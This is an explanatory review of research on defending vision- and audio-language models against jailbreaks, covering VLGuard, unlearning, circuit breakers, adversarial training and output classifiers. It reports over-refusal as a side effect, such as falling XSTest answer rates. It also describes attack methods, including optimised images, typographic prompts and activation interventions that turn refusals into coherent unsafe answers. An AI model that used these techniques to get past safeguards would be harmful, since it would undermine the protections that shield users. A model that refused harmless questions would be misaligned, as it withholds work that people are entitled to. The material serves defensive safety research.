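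Zong and colleagues' remedy was VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 requests and example answers written by GPT-4V. Each harmful image, such as a hateful meme, comes with a request and an answer that refuses it and explains why. Each harmless image comes with one request to answer and one to refuse, so a model can't learn to decide whether to refuse from the image alone. Training LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples took less than an hour on two graphics processors.

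The researchers also trained the model on an existing set of text safety examples, along with the same ordinary examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version failed to refuse.

| Safety training | Typed jailbreak | FigStep | Harmful images | Harmful requests about harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.27% | 90.40% | 72.62% | 87.46% |
| Text examples | 8.90% | 87.00% | 56.57% | 85.13% |
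| VLGuard | 13.08% | 0.00% | 0.23% | 0.90% |

The text examples worked well against a typed jailbreak but did almost nothing against FigStep. VLGuard worked against both, although it contains no FigStep images. It does contain memes with writing in them, so FigStep may not have been completely new to the model. In a better test of generalisation, the researchers left out all the privacy examples, and the model still refused every harmful image about privacy.

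The training made the model somewhat too cautious. LLaVA answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, some of which sound dangerous, before the training and 80.8% after it. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples in its training, it answered only 41.6%. The version trained with those examples still answered more than Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built on, which answered 74.0%.

VLGuard offered less protection against optimised images. With access to the trained model's weights, the researchers could still find images that made its answers more toxic, though less toxic than the original model's under the same attack. Roh and colleagues also cite later work in which existing defences for vision-language models either made the models refuse too much or failed on complicated requests with several images.

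### Unlearning harmful text

The failure of text examples seemed to show that safety training needs images, but Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, got a very different result on the same model. Their method, textual unlearning, makes harmful answers less likely as well as teaching the model to refuse. It changes only the language model and minimises

L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

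L_harm is the loss on a harmful answer to a harmful request. The minus sign means training raises this loss, which makes the answer less likely. L_refuse is the loss on a refusal to the same request. L_keep is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new models' outputs on ordinary questions, and it limits how much training changes the model's other behaviour.

The researchers compared this with training on images, using both unlearning and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The two test sets were Jailbreak in Pieces, which pairs vague typed requests with optimised images, and miniJailBreakV, which mixes attacks from several sources. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

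| Training for LLaVA-1.5 7B | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.69% | 37.50% | |
| Unlearning, text | 7.52% | 1.79% | 2.21 hours |
| Unlearning, FigStep images | 28.47% | 21.03% | 14.71 hours |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep images | 61.11% | 38.22% | 13.68 hours |
| Fine-tuning, varied JailBreakV images | 7.86% | 6.79% | 14.26 hours |

Textual unlearning was the most effective and took less than a sixth of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that images add no benefit, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of images because the text data covered many more kinds of harm than FigStep's small set of typographic images. When the image data was varied too, fine-tuning did nearly as well on Jailbreak in Pieces. It also succeeded on miniJailBreakV, though this is less surprising because its training examples came from the same larger collection.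 The researchers also say that the range of harms matters more than the modality.

The training method also seems to matter. With the same FigStep images, unlearning reduced successful attacks much more than fine-tuning did. Chakraborty and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to begin with a refusal, so once an attack gets past the opening, the model continues with the harmful answer. Unlearning also penalises the continuation. In one example, the unlearned model started to explain how to make the drug equipment in a picture, then declined mid-sentence. This may be why unlearning on text carried over to images when Zong and colleagues' text examples did not, although the two studies also used different text data and different attacks.

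Accuracy on questions about images hardly changed, going from 68.17% to 68.54%. But on held-out text questions, the answers' average score from a model that predicts human preferences fell from 0.49 to 0.31. Neither test was designed to catch needless refusals. The attacks also came from fixed collections, so none was built to defeat the unlearned model. *VLSBench* gives another reason for caution, since text-only safety training did worse there when only the picture revealed the danger.

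### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to stop harmful answers while the model was producing them. They reasoned that attackers can disguise a request in countless ways, but the model must still pass through similar internal states to write the harmful answer. Blocking those states should therefore work against new attacks, including attacks through images.

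Training uses one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations. If h is the original model's internal state on a harmful text and h′ the new model's state on the same text, and g and g′ are the corresponding states on an ordinary text, the loss is

L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖g − g′‖

The first part falls to zero when the new state is at right angles to the old one, as when (4, 3) becomes (−3, 4). The second part keeps ordinary states where they were. The weight a starts high and b starts at zero, and the two are equal at the end of training.

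A model that already refuses well rarely enters the harmful states, so there would be little to train on. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from the harmful set and kept only the answers.

They tested the method on typed requests, using attacks that were not in the training data. The table gives some results for Mistral 7B. For comparison, it includes a version adversarially trained against optimised suffixes.

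| Test | Original model | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Jailbreaks developed on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
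| *Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10)* | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

The attack on input vectors is the most relevant to images because it directly changes the vectors that enter the language model. It gives the attacker more freedom than a picture does, but succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3 8B.

Zou and colleagues then applied circuit breakers to a multimodal model and attacked it with projected gradient descent, the bounded pixel search used to make the 2023 images. They report that the model reliably resisted the attack images and scored almost as well as before on capability tests. Rando and colleagues' results on Chameleon provide some independent support, although the altered Chameleon model often produced gibberish.

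The gibberish isn't surprising, because the loss pushes the model out of the harmful state without specifying which state should replace it. It also shows how this training differs from good character, since a person who won't help with a crime can say so and perhaps offer something better.

The method also depends on recognising harmful answers from the model's internal states. Advice that is dangerous only because of what a photograph shows, such as recommending the railway track for a picnic, may produce internal states much like those for ordinary travel advice. Training on openly harmful texts might not cover such an answer.

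### How ordinary training removes refusals

Companies often fine-tune an open model on their own recordings so that it handles a particular accent or subject. Roh and colleagues tested whether this could weaken refusals even when all the recordings were harmless. They trained three audio-language models on spoken questions and answers, then played them AdvBench's harmful requests in a synthetic voice.

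Training on some harmless recordings weakened safety much more than training on others. Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after training on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests, but only to 5.38% after training on a random quarter. On a second set of harmful requests, training on the closest quarter raised the rate much less, from 14.16% to 26.30%.

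To test whether the sound itself mattered, the researchers trained two of the models on either the recordings or their transcripts. The table shows the rates of harmful answers to spoken AdvBench requests, again using the closest quarter.

| Model | Before training | After text training | After audio training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 2.12% | 20.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.19% | 16.35% | 9.42% |

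Audio training weakened refusals in Audio Flamingo 3, while text training strengthened them. Both kinds weakened refusals in Qwen2.5-Omni, text training more so. Roh and colleagues attribute this to how each model connects its audio encoder to its language model. In Audio Flamingo 3, a projector compresses audio into a narrow region far from the text vectors on which the model learned to refuse. Refusals there are fragile, and training on harmless audio teaches the model to comply with inputs from that region. Qwen2.5-Omni passes its audio vectors on with little change, so they stay closer to text. Text training then acts directly on the region its refusals depend on.

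The two models use language models of the same type and size, which makes this explanation more plausible. But they differ in other ways, and it doesn't explain why text training made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than it was before. The rates also varied a lot between training runs. Training Kimi-Audio on random selections of 25%, 50% and 75% of the recordings gave rates of 5.38%, 2.88% and 32.69%, so small differences between conditions may mean little.

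After audio training, the refusal signal collapsed in the late layers of both models. Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognised harm but had stopped refusing. The audio encoders didn't change during training, but that alone doesn't show that the language model still recognised the harm. The signal is also poorly measured in Qwen2.5-Omni, because the researchers compared 519 requests the model refused with only one it answered.

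The better evidence is that a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the rate on AdvBench down to nearly zero in all three models, so the models must still have been able to tell which requests were harmful. But such instructions can cause many needless refusals, as in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*.

Choosing training recordings far from harmful content also helped Audio Flamingo 3, which refused more often than it had before training, but Qwen2.5-Omni still became less safe. Recordings that taught the models to reason before answering reduced safety less than the others did. After training on them, a model sometimes began to go along with a harmful request, then identified the problem while reasoning and stopped complying.

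### What a good safety score can hide

Two models can refuse the same requests but differ in how easily someone could remove those refusals. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) studies this with requests whose text and image are harmless separately but dangerous together. In one example, a user with cold hands asks for the warmest place to put them, and the image shows a fire.

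They first compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Pragma-VL, an existing method, uses about 123,000 annotated examples, a reward model and reinforcement learning. The simpler method was fine-tuning on 1,400 examples that the researchers generated with another model. On the SIUO benchmark, the model gave safe answers 26.3% of the time before either method was applied, about 60% with Pragma-VL and 69.5% with the simpler method. The simpler method also caused far fewer needless refusals, 7.0% compared with more than 40%. This supports Zong and colleagues' finding that a small set of examples with images can change behaviour substantially, though the 1,400 examples targeted exactly the kind of harm in the test.

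Lee and colleagues then looked for the source of these refusals in the models' activations. Several standard methods found directions that separated dangerous combinations from harmless ones almost perfectly, but removing those directions didn't remove the refusals unless it also ruined the text. For example, removing the difference between the average activations for dangerous and harmless combinations lowered the rate of safe answers by 11.7 percentage points, hardly more than the 10.5 points from removing a random direction.

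A different intervention, aimed at the model's choice between refusing and complying, turned most refusals into unsafe but coherent answers. It worked on models trained by either method and also made them comply with openly harmful typed requests. An intervention built from such requests also weakened refusals of dangerous combinations. Refusals of the two kinds of harm therefore seem to depend on a shared mechanism for responding to danger, separate from the one that recognises it. This shared mechanism could help refusals spread from text to images, but it also means that one internal change can weaken both kinds of refusal.

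Lee and colleagues also argue that the audit reveals shallow training, because safety fell by 64.7 points in the cheaply trained Qwen model and by 54.9 to 57.1 points in the Pragma-VL versions. That ranking is doubtful because other figures in the paper put the cheaply trained model at 76.2% safe before the intervention and 18.7% after it. That fall of 57.5 points would leave almost no difference between the models. The intervention also requires access to a model's internals, so it doesn't show that a user could cause a similar fall with a picture.

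### What OpenAI tests in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) briefly describes a test with disallowed requests that combine text and images, which OpenAI first used for its ChatGPT Agent. The score is the share of responses that a grader classifies as safe. Astra generally scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

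The card reports jailbreaks separately. One test uses a fixed set of difficult prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks. Attacker models wrote these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training. In another test, attackers adapt to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra passes only if it resists every attempt within the attacker's budget. This demanding standard is sensible, given how well repeated attempts worked in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. OpenAI says Astra is its most robust frontier model so far on both tests.

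Neither section mentions optimised images or audio. The image test measures whether Astra handles ordinary harmful requests that include a picture, and the jailbreak tests measure how well it resists hostile prompts. A model could do well on both and still fail against an image built to disable its refusals. Publishing results for the same jailbreaks when typed, written in an image and spoken would make it much easier to tell how well Astra's robustness carries over to images and audio.

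### Adversarial training and outer safeguards

The most direct defence against an optimised image is to train on such images. In adversarial training, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

average over x of max L(θ, x + δ), where every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

Here δ is a perturbation within the bound ε, and L is the loss on the answer the model should give. For each training image x, a search finds the perturbation that raises L the most, and the model then learns to answer correctly despite it. The worst perturbation changes as the weights change, so the search has to run again. If each search takes ten gradient calculations, every training step needs 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

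The protection is also incomplete, because the model is trained only against the perturbations that this search finds. The results for Mistral show the same problem in text. Adversarial training cut the success rate of optimised suffixes to 7.8%, but jailbreaks developed on another model still worked 68.7% of the time. The model's conversation score also fell from 7.60 to 6.00, though part of the fall may be because its developers had used only supervised fine-tuning.

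A related method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the model's activations instead of its input. When Lee and colleagues used it to protect the layers they were going to attack, safety fell by 22.4 points instead of 64.7. That was close to the best case for the defence, since a real defender wouldn't know which layers an attacker would choose.

OpenAI's results are more encouraging about adversarial training in general. Astra was trained against an automated attacker, and its resistance carried over to different attackers. In OpenAI's own test, it withstood 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions in outside material. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, however, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

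Input filters, which sit outside the model and check a request before the model answers, can catch some of what training misses. Zou and colleagues note that filters for improbable text work only against attackers who don't adapt to them, and that other input defences need a lot of computation. A filter that checks images needs its own encoder, which an attacker might also be able to fool.

An output classifier, like the one OpenAI ran on voice transcripts in 2024, judges the answer and doesn't need to process the perturbed input. The chance that harmful text gets through is

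P(harm) = P(model complies) × P(classifier misses it, given that the model complied)

If a model complies with 2% of attacks and the classifier misses 5% of those answers, 0.1% of attacks get through. But the 5% has to be measured on answers that attacks produced, because a classifier may do well on typical harmful text and still miss the borderline cases that the model also misjudged. An attacker might also ask for the answer in a form that the classifier doesn't recognise.

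OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so the scores reflect the model's own behaviour. It also trains Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially dangerous.

Outer safeguards have the most trouble with the kind of harm Lee and colleagues studied. If a model tells someone with cold hands that the bright spot on the left looks ideal, a classifier needs the picture to detect the danger, and must then make the same judgement the model failed to make.
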